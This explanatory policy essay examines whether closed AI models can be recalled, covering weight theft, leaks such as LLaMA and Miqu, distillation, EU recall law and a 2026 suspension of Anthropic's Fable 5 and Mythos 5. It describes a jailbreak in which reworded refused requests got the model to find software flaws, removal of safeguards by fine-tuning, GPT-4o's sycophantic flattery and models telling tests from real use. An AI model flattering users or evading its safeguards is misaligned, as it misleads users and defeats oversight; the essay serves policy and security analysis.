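# Can a closed AI model be recalled? Weight theft, leaks and distillation

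## What does it mean to recall an AI model?

Recalling an AI model means withdrawing it after release so that nobody outside its developer can use it. Recalling a car is laborious because customers have the car at home, but customers of most leading AI models never have a copy of the model. They send requests over the internet to servers that the developer or a partner controls, and the developer can end their access within minutes by refusing those requests. Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay 16 hours after launch because it produced toxic messages.

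However, shutting down a model does not necessarily end access to its capabilities. Suppose a model turns out to give real help with designing a pathogen, and its developer shuts it down the same day. If somebody copied the model beforehand, trained another model on its answers, or built an equally capable one from scratch, that help is still available from people the developer cannot cut off. This possibility matters for policy because a well-known argument for caution about openly published models rests on the assumption that developers can recall closed ones.

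### Weights and access

A model's weights are numbers that a training program adjusts over many examples. Once training ends, they determine how the model turns an input, such as a question, into an output. Running the model also requires its architecture (the code that lays out its layers and connections) and inference code, which applies the weights to an input. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) notes that outsiders can write the inference code themselves or have a chatbot write it. So for practical purposes, anyone who has the weights and knows the architecture has the model.

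Weights are also just files. In 2023, Seger and colleagues wrote that they are usually under 256 gigabytes, which fits on a portable drive. But training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a research synthesis that drew on more than 100 experts and on nominees from over 30 countries and international organisations.

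The same report describes seven levels of access. At the lowest, nobody outside the company can use the model. At the second, people can use it only through a particular application. At the third, outside users and programs can send requests to the model through an interface called an API, and at the fourth, the API also lets customers adapt the model to their needs. Models at these four levels are closed, because the weights stay with the developer. At the remaining three levels, anyone may download the weights, with or without the training data and code, and with or without restrictions on use. These models are often called "open source", but "open-weight" is more accurate for most of them, because the developer withholds the training data and code.

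Adapting a model usually means fine-tuning it, which is training the finished model further on a smaller set of examples. Doctors might want a version that drafts medical notes, and speakers of a minority language might want one that handles their language well. Fine-tuning takes far less money, skill and computing power than training from scratch, but it can also undo the training that makes a model refuse dangerous requests. The provider can inspect the examples first when a customer fine-tunes through an API, but not when the customer has the weights. Users can remove some safeguards without any fine-tuning. Seger and colleagues report that users of Stable Diffusion, an open image generator, could disable its safety filter by deleting a single line of code.

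### Patching, rolling back, withdrawing, removing

A developer who discovers a danger after release has several remedies, which vary widely in how much they undo. *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023), an incident-response guide for AI developers, lists most of them.

The mildest option is to patch the safeguards. A provider can filter the model's outputs, cap the number of requests per hour, reduce how much text the model can take into account, or stop it from browsing the web. On a closed model, these changes reach every user at once. The developer of an open-weight model can also publish a corrected version, but each user decides whether to install it, and those who want to exploit the flaw have good reason not to. A patch also tends to leave the underlying ability in place. O'Brien and colleagues caution that training on human feedback steers a model away from dangerous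 outputs without removing its ability to produce them.

Rolling back means replacing the current version with an earlier one. This works if the new version introduced the danger. It may not work if the danger came from users, who keep finding ways to get more out of a model after release, for instance by connecting it to other software or setting it up as an agent that gives itself subtasks. The same methods may well work on the earlier version. The guide therefore allows for pulling earlier versions along with the current one when it is unclear whether rolling back would solve the problem.

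A developer can block one user, limit access to a list of approved customers, or take the model off the market. It can go further by cutting the power to the servers or destroying the weights. Unless it destroys the weights, it can restore the service later. Withdrawing a model can harm customers who have built products on it, and O'Brien and colleagues warn that in some industries a sudden shutdown could lead to deaths. A cautious company may also lose business to a less cautious rival. O'Brien and colleagues recommend agreeing with customers in advance that access may be withdrawn, and preparing fallback systems. These measures depend on the developer controlling access. They exclude open-weight models from their guide because they believe nobody could enforce most of the restrictions, and they advise particular care where a partner company holds a copy of the weights.

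Removing a capability from the world is a different task, and no developer can do it alone. Every copy of the model would have to be deleted, along with every other model with the same ability. (The "removal of dangerous capabilities" in the guide's list means altering one model so that it loses a skill.) *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), a report by the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, an agency of the US Department of Commerce, concluded that once a capability appears in one open-weight model, it may be impossible to remove it completely from the stock of such models. Hosting sites such as Hugging Face can delete a model, and Bengio and colleagues think that this puts a significant barrier in the way of casual misusers. It does not stop a determined person who can find a copy elsewhere or has one on disk. A model can also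 be released without a host, as when the French company Mistral released Mixtral 8x7B over BitTorrent, a file-sharing protocol that no single party controls.

One of the invented scenarios in *Deployment corrections* shows the difference, although it was written for another purpose. The weights of Company B's best model leak, and people use the leaked model to devise attacks on Company C's closed model. Company C's filters cannot keep up, and its model begins to give out dangerous information, including a process for developing airborne rabies. Company C withdraws its model, obtains a copy of the leaked one, trains its defences against it and eventually restores the service. At the end of the scenario, the leaked model is still in circulation and nobody has tried to get it back.

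### Recall in European law

The European Union's AI Act defines both "recall" and "withdrawal". According to the European Commission's *Article 3* page, a recall is any measure aimed at returning an AI system to its provider, or at "taking out of service or disabling the use" of a system that deployers already have. A withdrawal is a measure aimed at keeping a system that is still in the supply chain from reaching the market.

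Two features of this wording matter for models that people can copy. First, it defines a recall by the aim of a measure, so a provider could carry out a recall in the legal sense while the software kept running on thousands of machines. Second, "deployer" excludes anyone who uses a system in a personal, non-professional activity, so the definition does not cover taking a system back from a hobbyist who has downloaded the weights.

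Both definitions also concern AI systems, such as chatbots, rather than the models inside them. Yet the Act's strongest power over general-purpose models (those that can competently perform a wide range of tasks) uses the same words. The Commission may, where necessary and appropriate, request a provider to restrict the supply of a model, withdraw it or recall it, according to the European Commission's *Article 93* page. This power applies from 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 93*. The Commission can also request milder measures, such as mitigating a systemic risk if an evaluation under Article 92 raises serious and substantiated concern about it. For such evaluations, the Commission can appoint independent experts and request access to the model through an API or to its source code, according to the European Commission's *Article 92* page. The Commission's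 AI Office may talk to the provider before any request is made, and if the provider offers to mitigate a systemic risk, the Commission can make the offer binding and close the matter.

Article 3 does not define the recall of a *model*, but if the definition for systems carries over, a recall requires a provider who can reach the copies. A company that serves its model only through an API can do this easily, because disabling the service disables the model for every deployer. A company that has published the weights can only take down the download page and ask deployers to delete their copies. If a thief has the weights, the Commission's request goes to the victim of the theft, who never supplied the thief and cannot disable the copy. A model that a rival has trained on the first model's answers is presumably a separate model with a separate provider, to whom the Commission would have to send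 a separate request.

### The case for stricter testing of open models

The difference between the two kinds of release underlies an argument that recurs throughout the literature on open models. Spelled out, it runs as follows:

1. A developer who has published a model's weights cannot recall the model.
2. A developer who keeps the weights and serves the model through an API can recall it.
3. Testing before release misses some dangers, which come to light only afterwards.
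4. Therefore, open release calls for stricter testing beforehand than closed release does.

Hardly anyone disputes that published weights cannot be recalled. Seger and colleagues write that open release has no "undo" function, the NTIA says that developers "cannot rescind access to the weights", and Bengio and colleagues write that released weights "cannot be recalled".

The claim about closed models gets much less attention, and the three texts mostly leave it implicit. They do say that the host controls the service. Bengio and colleagues point out that hosts of closed models can roll out fixes to everyone, and Seger and colleagues point out that an API lets a company enforce restrictions on its users. Whether controlling the service also means controlling the capability is a separate question.

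O'Brien and colleagues give several reasons why testing is fallible. The tools for assessing models are at an early stage. Some dangers arise only when a model interacts with other systems or is used by inventive criminals, and some arise because people later find ways to improve its performance. Bengio and colleagues add that it has recently become more common for models to distinguish a test from real use, so a dangerous ability could go unnoticed before release.

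Seger and colleagues draw the strongest version of this conclusion. They expect that some highly capable models will be too risky to publish, at least initially, and they want every decision about publishing such a model to rest on a rigorous risk assessment that considers how others might fine-tune it for misuse. Bengio and colleagues say that developers of open-weight models should apply the established tests for closed models and additional ones, although their report otherwise refrains from specific policy recommendations. The NTIA wanted the US government to set criteria for which models should undergo testing before their weights become widely available, but it declined to recommend restrictions on publishing weights. It found that the evidence in July 2024 could not show either that restrictions were warranted or that they never would be.

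People who hold a model's weights can remove its safeguards and work unobserved, which would justify stricter testing even if no model, open or closed, could be recalled. Irreversibility is a further argument for stricter testing, but it rests on a comparison between open and closed models. The NTIA assessed "marginal risk", meaning the risk that open weights add to what closed models and other technologies already pose. That comparison depends on how well the developer of a closed model can keep control of it.

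### How a closed model's abilities can get out

A capability escapes when people can use it and the original developer can no longer cut them off. This can happen in four ways, three of which involve copying from the closed model.

An intruder or a disloyal employee may steal the weights by copying them without authorisation, which security specialists call exfiltration. Bengio and colleagues warn that stolen weights would pose much the same risks as published ones, possibly without any of the mitigations, since a thief has no reputation or customers to lose.

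Weights can also leak, meaning that someone who received them legitimately passes them on. Although Seger and colleagues favour keeping the riskiest models closed, they wrote in a footnote that "we should expect model weight leaks to be frequent". They had in mind LLaMA, a language model that Meta shared with selected researchers in 2023. It was on the public internet about a week later.

Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. It does not require access to the teacher's weights, so anyone who can send the teacher enough questions can attempt it. Developers routinely distil their own models. Distillation is unauthorised when it breaks the teacher's terms of use or access rules, and US agencies and laboratories then call it "adversarial" or "malicious". Models with downloadable weights can carry such terms too. Meta's licence for Llama 2,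 for example, forbade using its outputs to train other large language models. The student is a new model with its own weights, so it still works after the teacher is switched off.

Abilities also spread without copying, when another developer reaches the same level with its own data, methods and computing power. This gets cheaper with time. Seger and colleagues cite estimates that GPT-3, the most powerful model of its kind in June 2020, cost at least $4.6 million to train, and that by September 2022 better chips and more efficient algorithms had made an equally powerful model theoretically available for $450,000. The NTIA used the term "policymaking runway" for the lag between a capability appearing in leading closed models and appearing in open-weight ones, and urged the government to measure it. By February 2026, Bengio and colleagues put the lag at less than a year on prominent benchmarks.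 That figure does not separate copying from independent development. The distinction matters for recall because even a developer that fully protects its weights and outputs can delay a capability's spread only until someone else builds it independently.

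## What does switching off a closed model undo?

On Tuesday 9 June 2026, Anthropic, the US company behind the Claude models, released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which run on the same underlying model. Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards against cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of organisations in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for defensive security work. Both models were offline by the end of Friday 12 June. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company disabled them for all customers after receiving a government directive at 5:21 pm.

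The directive was an export control that barred foreign nationals from using the models without a licence. Under US rules, giving controlled technology to a foreign national counts as an export even if that person is in the United States, so the ban covered some of Anthropic's staff. It did not cover American customers, but according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company could not reliably verify nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone. Reddie (2026) notes in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* that a total shutdown may also have served a political purpose.

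Access came back in stages. On 26 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick allowed a list of approved organisations to use Mythos 5 again. On 30 June, he lifted the controls on both models. Fable 5 returned on 1 July with an additional classifier, a smaller AI system that blocks requests and answers that look dangerous. The public had used Fable 5 for three days before losing access for nearly three weeks.

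### The reasons for the order

Officials acted after Amazon told them about a jailbreak, a technique for getting past a model's safeguards. Amazon researchers had found that when Fable 5 refused a request, rewording it could get the model to do much of the same work, including finding flaws in software. In *‘Fix this code’*, Kahn (2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised the finding in a call with the White House, and that it is unclear why Amazon was testing the safeguards. Amazon competes with Anthropic but has also invested $13 billion in it, according to Jacobs in *Anthropic's Fable 5 shutdown ends with tougher safeguards and federal approval*.

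Reuters and Bloomberg both saw Lutnick's letter of 12 June but described it differently. Reuters reports that Lutnick named a risk of military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern deploying the models (*US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, The Straits Times, 2026). Bloomberg reports that he gave no basis for the restrictions, although he cited laws on civilian technology that a foreign military could use for intelligence (*Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*, The Straits Times). Both accounts can be true if Lutnick named a risk without offering evidence for it.

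David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of science and technology advisers, wrote on social media that the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, and that "Dario refused", according to The Tribune's *US Govt's export controls on Anthropic tied to safety fix*. Sacks also argued that a company that had promoted Mythos as a "cyberweapon" could hardly dismiss a way around its safeguards as minor.

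Anthropic said the jailbreak exposed nothing unique. In its own tests, less capable models, including its Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot, found the same vulnerabilities. In one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a vulnerability, and all eight other models Anthropic tried could do the same.

These results come from Anthropic, which has the most to gain from them, and its first account was incomplete. In its statement of 12 June, the company mentioned only "previously known, minor vulnerabilities" and left out the exploit code. Some outside support comes from Katie Moussouris, a security specialist who has advised the US government and whom Anthropic asked to review Amazon's paper. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she writes that the researchers used a mix of known flaws and flaws they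 had planted, and that what they got from the model was ordinary defensive work. About 100 security professionals signed an open letter against the controls, but she says her colleagues had not read the paper. The technical case against the order therefore rests largely on Anthropic's tests and one reviewer Anthropic chose. The officials quoted in the press offered no test results of their own.

Testers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, examined the safeguards before the model returned. According to Anthropic, they tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that these were "extraordinarily strong". This is Anthropic's summary of their view, and it concerns the safeguards as a whole, not the decision to shut the model down. If the summary is accurate, it is hard to reconcile with the order, because the same department had restricted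 the model while the old safeguards were in place.

### What the shutdown achieved

The shutdown ended all customer use of both models within hours. How much that helped depends on which abilities were of concern. If Anthropic's tests are right, an attacker who lost access to the jailbroken Fable 5 could have done the same work with another model that evening.

The loss of Mythos 5 mattered more. Anthropic claims that it can find and exploit software vulnerabilities more effectively than any other model, and Kahn reports that Mythos was the first model to complete both of the UK AI Security Institute's simulated hacking exercises. For two weeks, nobody could use those abilities through Anthropic's servers, including the Glasswing partners who wanted them for defence. But nobody had publicly shown that the jailbreak gave access to anything on that level, and Anthropic and Moussouris both deny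 that it did.

It also gave Anthropic time to work on a patch while nobody could exploit the weakness. The company trained the new classifier to recognise the behaviour in Amazon's report, and says it blocks the technique in over 99% of cases. When it blocks a request, Opus 4.8 answers instead. Anthropic's figure covers only that technique, although the Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #76* describes the new system as one that "detects and blocks jailbreak attempts with high accuracy". Anthropic expects people to find other techniques, and thinks it is probably impossible to make any model fully resistant.

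Moussouris had written that the behaviour "cannot meaningfully be fixed" and that any attempt would make the model worse for defenders. The 99% figure conflicts with her claim less than it seems to, because Anthropic concedes that the new classifier flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, which is the sort of drawback she predicted. The company could block the technique, but only by also blocking some of the legitimate work that resembles it.

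Finally, Anthropic had logs. It requires customers of Fable 5 to let it keep their data for 30 days so that it can investigate jailbreaks. Records from the day of release would have lasted until 9 July, more than a week after the model came back. Anthropic had these logs because it hosts the model, and would have had them without a shutdown. But the shutdown let investigators study three days of use without new requests arriving. Anthropic did not say in either of its posts whether anyone other than Amazon had used the technique in that time.

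### What it could not reach

Customers still had any Fable 5 output they had saved between Tuesday and Friday. Most of it was presumably harmless, but a list of flaws in a widely used program remains useful to an attacker until somebody fixes them. Anthropic could at least check its logs to see what the model had written, which the publisher of an open-weight model cannot do. Saved answers can also be used to train another model, which is what Moonshot is accused of doing with Fable 5's answers.

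Knowledge of the jailbreak also survived the shutdown. By 15 June, three days later, Moussouris had described the technique on her company's website and Kahn had reported it in *Fortune*. The order had turned a finding that few people had seen into international news. That knowledge was useless while the model was offline, but after 1 July only the new classifier guarded against the jailbreak, and it would not do so on a stolen copy.

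The order also did not affect comparable models elsewhere. Lutnick could instruct Anthropic about Fable and Mythos, but the other models that had reproduced Amazon's results remained available throughout. Moussouris points out that US export controls cannot reach foreign and open-weight systems, and predicts that many of these will match Fable and Mythos within months. She gives no evidence for this, but it fits Bengio and colleagues' estimate that open-weight models trail closed ones by less than a year. Reddie explains that open-weight models have so far avoided export restrictions because nobody can contain their distribution once they are published. The government therefore used export controls on the kind of model where they could work, though they may have been needed more elsewhere.

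After the episode, Anthropic began drafting a scale for the severity of jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The draft has four criteria:

- how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools
- how many different harmful tasks it works for
- how little effort it takes to turn it into an attack
- how easily others can obtain the technique.

The first criterion is also a sensible test of whether a recall is worthwhile, because switching off one model removes little if other widely available models can do the same thing. But Anthropic has an interest in a standard under which its own model would have stayed online. The criterion also creates a problem when several companies offer models with the same dangerous ability. Each company can truthfully say that withdrawing its own model would make little difference, and the ability remains available from all of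 them.

### An ordinary rollback

A rollback can undo much more when the problem is a model's manner rather than a sought-after ability. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. Users soon noticed that it had become sycophantic, flattering them and agreeing with almost anything they said. A week after the update, OpenAI wrote that the new version had also validated doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. The company began restoring the previous version on 28 April and finished about a day later. OpenAI had not caught the problem in testing before launch, although some testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off.

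This was close to the best case for a developer. OpenAI still had an earlier version without the fault, and hardly anyone had a reason to keep the faulty one. The company could not take back advice that people had already followed, but it could stop the model from giving more of it.

Anthropic's customers also fell back on an earlier model, Opus 4.8, which stayed online throughout. But Opus 4.8 was among the models that reproduced Amazon's results. Going back one version removed ChatGPT's excessive flattery, but it left the ability that had worried the US government available in Anthropic's services. O'Brien and colleagues allow for pulling earlier versions too in cases like this.

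### Customers, resellers and money

O'Brien and colleagues divide the response to an incident into four stages: preparing, monitoring and analysing the model's use, carrying out the correction, and recovering. In June 2026, Anthropic carried out the correction in hours, but its preparation was weaker. It had monitoring, data retention and other models to fall back on, but it could not separate the users covered by the order from the rest. A developer that cannot do this has to cut off every user, even when a partial recall would be enough.

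Much of that burden falls on customers, who may not know where they are using the model. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, advises companies to search for it in sales platforms, code-management tools and automated agents. Some software moves to the newest model automatically, so a business could have come to depend on Fable 5 without anyone choosing it. Switching to Opus 4.8 keeps the software running, but the customer may first need to check its contracts, its data-handling rules and the quality of the substitute's work. Fable 5 had been on sale for only three days, which must have limited the damage. A model that businesses had relied on for a year would be much harder to withdraw.

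A recall also has to cut off access through resellers. Customers could get Fable 5 from Anthropic directly or through the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Greenberg Traurig told clients to check whether any provider was still sending requests to the suspended models through a secondary platform. On 30 June, Anthropic said it would restore access on its own services the next day, but promised access through the three cloud companies only "as quickly as possible".

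Anthropic also had commercial reasons to resist. According to The Straits Times, it had filed confidentially for a stock market listing a few weeks earlier and was last valued at more than $900 billion. In its 12 June statement, it objected to "recalling a commercial model deployed to hundreds of millions of people" over a narrow jailbreak, and argued that applying the same standard across the industry would essentially halt new releases. If Sacks's account is accurate, the company had already declined to withdraw the model voluntarily.

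The government secured this withdrawal quickly, but its power to compel one is uncertain. Export-control specialists told Reuters that the regulations do not cover remote access to a model, The Straits Times reports. Anthropic complied anyway, under threat of criminal and civil penalties, and negotiated the return of its models. According to The Straits Times' *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable, Mythos AI models*, it agreed to look for security risks, work with the government on future releases and report malicious activity. Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, adds that Lutnick kept the option of reimposing the controls, and that some European lawmakers called Washington's ability to cut off access a "kill switch" and a reason for Europe to secure its own AI. If other governments respond by backing models that Washington cannot switch off,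 the power will cover fewer models each time it is used.

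## Have the weights of restricted models been stolen or leaked?

Switching off a closed model ends access to it only if nobody else has the weights. Since 2022, people have publicly posted the weights of at least three restricted models online: NovelAI's image generator, Meta's language model LLaMA, and a language model from Mistral. No such case is publicly known for the flagship models of OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, although intruders or employees have obtained other confidential material at all three.

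### Three models that got out

NovelAI sells subscriptions to software that writes stories and draws anime-style pictures. In October 2022, a few days after the company launched its image generator, an intruder broke into its code repositories. The generator's weights soon appeared on the message board 4chan, along with the company's source code. Because NovelAI had made the generator by fine-tuning Stable Diffusion, many hobbyists already had the software and graphics cards to run the leaked weights without paying for a subscription.

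LLaMA was a more important model, and it leaked without a break-in. Meta offered it on 24 February 2023 to researchers who applied and accepted a non-commercial licence, according to *Runaway LLaMA*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. It came in four sizes, from 7 billion to 65 billion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights), and outperformed GPT-3 on all 20 tasks in Meta's tests. Vice's *Facebook’s Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online* says academics, civil society groups, government bodies and industry laboratories could all apply, and Meta decided case by case. A week after the offer, a download link appeared on 4chan and, CyberScoop reported, "quickly proliferated across the internet".

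An independent researcher known as shawwn, who helped spread the model, described the leak in an interview and published the transcript. Meta had sent each approved applicant a personal download link. One recipient turned the files into a torrent, a package that users download from one another's computers, and accidentally left the link inside. The torrent would have taken shawwn more than 16 hours to download, but he found the link among the first files to arrive and used it to download the model from Meta's servers at 220 megabytes a second. He was experimenting with the model within about half an hour, and then told everyone else about the link.

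### Why Meta could not get LLaMA back

Meta closed the link within two hours of that announcement, but shawwn already had the files. Ninety minutes later he had copied them to a Cloudflare storage service that doesn't charge for downloads and changed his download script to fetch them from there. Most storage services charge for every gigabyte downloaded, so giving away a large model would normally have cost him thousands of dollars. He assumes thousands of people got LLaMA through his copy, though he had no count.

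Meta then turned to copyright law. It asked Hugging Face to take down at least one page offering the model. In *Legal issue(s)*, Hugging Face staff member osanseviero announced an investigation and invited both sides to comment publicly, and Hugging Face's chief executive warned users not to upload the weights. On 20 March, 17 days after the leak, a contractor acting for Meta (2023) sent GitHub a notice about shawwn's repository, llama-dl, under the US Digital Millennium Copyright Act. Websites generally remove material when a copyright owner sends such a notice. The contractor said most copies of the repository probably infringed too, and GitHub applied the notice to the whole network of 403 repositories.

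The removal from GitHub was thorough, though Meta's lawyers took more than two weeks to reach a repository that one man had set up in a night. By shawwn's account, his script only fetched the model from his copy on Cloudflare, so deleting the script and its duplicates made the files harder to find but did not delete them. The files were also on the computers of everyone who had downloaded them, and the torrent would work for as long as some of those people stayed online. No company ran the torrent, so Meta had no company to send a notice to.

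Even if a website complies with a takedown notice, a user who thinks the notice is mistaken can contest it. According to GitHub's *Guide to Submitting a DMCA Counter Notice*, the site then restores the material after 10 to 14 days unless the copyright owner goes to court. In court, Meta would have had to argue that copyright covers weights, which is an open question because US copyright protects human authorship and a training program computes the weights.

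Meta could probably have identified the leaker by comparing the link in the torrent with its list of links it had sent out, as shawwn pointed out. Tracing leaks this way may deter future leakers, but it does not bring back any copies. Meta did not deny the leak, and told Vice that it still thought its approach balanced "responsibility and openness". In July 2023 it published LLaMA's successor, Llama 2, for anyone to download.

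In January 2024, an anonymous user posted a model called "Miqu" on Hugging Face, and users noticed that its answers resembled those of Mistral's commercial models. Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, confirmed on X that it was an old Mistral model, built on Llama 2, and that an over-enthusiastic employee of an early-access customer had leaked it. The files were a quantised version, in which the weights are rounded to save space, which lowers quality somewhat. They carried a watermark, which may have helped Mistral trace them. Mistral did not ask for the model back, and Mensch suggested on the Hugging Face page that the poster credit the company.

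Both language models leaked through outsiders who had received the weights legitimately. A company that serves its model only through an API avoids this risk, so these leaks are weak evidence of how well OpenAI or Anthropic protect their weights. Somebody would have to take those weights from the company itself or from a partner that runs the model for it.

### What intruders and insiders have taken instead

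People have broken into leading laboratories or abused their positions there several times. In the cases known so far, they took something other than weights, or at least nobody has shown that they took any.

In 2023, an outsider got into an internal forum at OpenAI and took details about GPT-4. OpenAI says the intruder reached only Slack channels open to the whole company, according to a Reuters investigation carried by The Indian Express. Leopold Aschenbrenner, then a researcher at the company, had warned in a memo titled "OpenAI is China's leading AI lab" that China could infiltrate OpenAI and study its technology. He shared the memo with some board members after the intrusion.

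The best-documented insider case comes from Google. In March 2024, prosecutors charged Linwei Ding, a software engineer, and said he had begun uploading confidential files to a personal cloud account in 2022. Within weeks of the first uploads, a Chinese technology company had offered him the job of chief technology officer, and he later founded his own company in China, according to ABC News' *Ex-Google software engineer charged with stealing AI technology*. The indictment covered more than 500 files, which described the "building blocks" of the data centres where Google trains and runs its models, according to ABC News' *Chinese national arrested after allegedly stealing AI trade secrets from Google*. Ding allegedly avoided detection by pasting material into Apple's Notes application and converting it to PDFs, a method that suits documents but would hardly work for hundreds of gigabytes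 of weights. A jury convicted him in January 2026.

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, made a similar accusation in August 2025, when it sued Xuechen Li, a former engineer. It alleged that he had copied trade secrets behind its Grok chatbot in July, shortly after accepting a job at OpenAI. The suit shows what xAI believed. It is not independent evidence of what Li took.

In April 2026, unauthorized users gained access to a restricted model, though apparently not to its weights. Anthropic had just announced Claude Mythos Preview, an earlier version of Mythos, which it offered only to selected companies because of its hacking abilities. A handful of people in a private online forum were using it the same day, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026). The group collects information about unreleased models and proved its access to Bloomberg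 with screenshots and a live demonstration, The Next Web reports. One member's job at an outside contractor helped the group get in, according to Fortune (2026). The group used Mythos regularly, though reportedly not for cybersecurity, according to Reuters' *Anthropic’s Mythos model accessed by unauthorized users, Bloomberg News reports* (2026).

Most of this comes from one anonymous source and the material that Bloomberg saw. CBS News' *Anthropic investigating possible breach of its Mythos AI model* reports that Anthropic confirmed only that it was investigating a report of access through a vendor's systems, and said it had found no compromise of its own systems. If that is right, the group was sending requests to a model that Anthropic still controlled, and Anthropic could shut them out. But the episode shows that restricting a model to listed customers can fail within a day, through a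 contractor who is not on the list.

Two groups of security researchers got further into the laboratories' own systems later that year. In July, researchers at the start-up Hacktron reached OpenAI's main code repository in under 72 hours and stopped before reading the code, according to Plumb's *Monorepos make coding agents more useful* (2026). OpenAI says the repository does not contain its models' weights. In October, AI agents run by another start-up, Cathedral, got into Anthropic's systems in less than 12 hours through flaws in other companies' business software. TechRadar's *AI startup claims it hacked Anthropic in 12 hours* reports that the agents reached Slack messages, meeting transcripts and salary data. Anthropic says that Cathedral did not access weights or source code, and that Anthropic's monitoring had flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it. It also accuses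 Cathedral of failing to disclose everything it had done.

Also in October, federal agents arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, a Saudi engineer at OpenAI. Staff had found an audio recorder hidden behind a television in an executive conference room, about two days after somebody had put it there. Prosecutors charged Alfozan with trying to intercept conversations, and say security staff later found a similar device in his bag, according to CBS News' *FBI arrests OpenAI employee for allegedly planting recording device in company offices*. He was in regular contact with a Saudi royal who wanted to recruit him for a new AI venture, according to a court filing reported by Reuters. No court has yet tested these allegations. OpenAI said that "at this time" it had no indication that he had improperly accessed or copied weights, source code or customer data, according to The Straits Times' *FBI arrests Saudi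 OpenAI engineer over covert recording device, DOJ says*.

Some former OpenAI employees told Reuters that the recorder did not surprise them. Five people familiar with the matter said that staff had warned leaders and the board about security since before ChatGPT's launch in late 2022. The staff who complained thought that outsiders, including foreign governments, could obtain sensitive information about OpenAI's technology fairly easily. Some concluded that management cared more about keeping up with Google and Anthropic. The sources are anonymous and may have grievances, but there are five of them, and Hacktron's route into the repository supports part of their account. OpenAI replied that it invests heavily in security, keeps its most sensitive work in separate repositories with strict access controls, and now reviews its internal tools regularly. Most of the complaints concerned access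 to code and research documents, so they do not establish that anyone could have taken the weights.

Information of this kind can still help a rival. Lebanon24's Arabic summary, *بعد فضيحة إنفيديا… من يحمي أسرار الذكاء الاصطناعي الأميركي؟*, reports that a former OpenAI researcher told Vox that internal messages may reveal how a company trains its models even if the intruders never get the weights. A rival that learns the methods must still find the data and computing power to train its own model, while stealing the weights would save it that expense and most of the time involved.

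### How much the lack of a confirmed theft proves

As of December 2026, no laboratory, court or government had publicly confirmed the theft of a leading laboratory's closed model weights. The lack of public confirmation is only limited evidence that no theft has occurred.

When someone copies a model's weights, the original keeps running and customers notice nothing. The company finds out only if its monitoring detects the copying or the copy turns up somewhere. OpenAI's staff found the recorder because it was a physical object plugged into the back of a television. Google, which has one of the world's largest security teams, confronted Ding about his uploads only in December 2023, more than a year after they began.

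Some thieves would also keep the theft secret. Whoever took NovelAI's weights published them, and the Mythos group gave a journalist a demonstration. But an intelligence service that had stolen a leading model would have good reason to keep quiet, because publicity would give its competitors the model and alert the victim. Known break-ins in general are similarly skewed toward those that the intruders disclose. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI as thezvi, observed in late October 2026 that most of the important hacks so far were done by security testers and so had caused no major damage. Security testers report their break-ins, often for a reward, so their share of the known cases will be higher than their share of all cases, perhaps much higher.

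A company that discovers a theft may not have to tell the public, either. US securities rules require listed companies to disclose cyberattacks that matter to investors, but OpenAI and Anthropic were still preparing to list their shares in autumn 2026. California's law on frontier AI, SB 53, requires large developers to report critical safety incidents to the state. These include the theft of weights if it results in death or injury, but the reports are exempt from public-records requests. OpenAI told its employees about the 2023 intrusion that April. The public learned of it in July 2024, when *The New York Times* reported the intrusion and that the company had not informed the FBI. OpenAI's executives had decided not to disclose it publicly because they believed the intruder had taken no customer data and was probably a private individual. A company about to sell shares would have a stronger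 motive to keep a theft secret than OpenAI had then.

How much the lack of reports lowers the probability of a secret theft depends on how likely the public would be to hear of one. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose somebody puts the probability that a secret theft has occurred at 20% before considering the lack of reports. The lack of reports lowers that to about 17% if the public would hear of one such theft in five, and to about 5% if it would hear of four in five.

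There are reasons to think that at least some thefts would become public. These companies employ thousands of people, some of whom talk to reporters, and US officials who publicly accuse Chinese companies of copying American models would have an obvious reason to publicize a proven theft. But intelligence agencies often keep such discoveries secret to protect how they made them. The available evidence does not support a confident estimate either way. However, it is very unlikely that anyone has posted a flagship model's weights on a public site, as happened with LLaMA, because users would have found and tested them within days.

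### Public leaks and secret thefts

A public leak and a secret theft both put weights beyond the developer's control, but they differ in who gets the model. After the LLaMA leak, anyone with a fast connection could download the model, including malicious users and Meta's competitors. A secret theft may benefit a single government or company, which is likely to be better organised than most people who download a torrent and may have specific plans for the model. The thief's copy could also leak later, spreading the model further.

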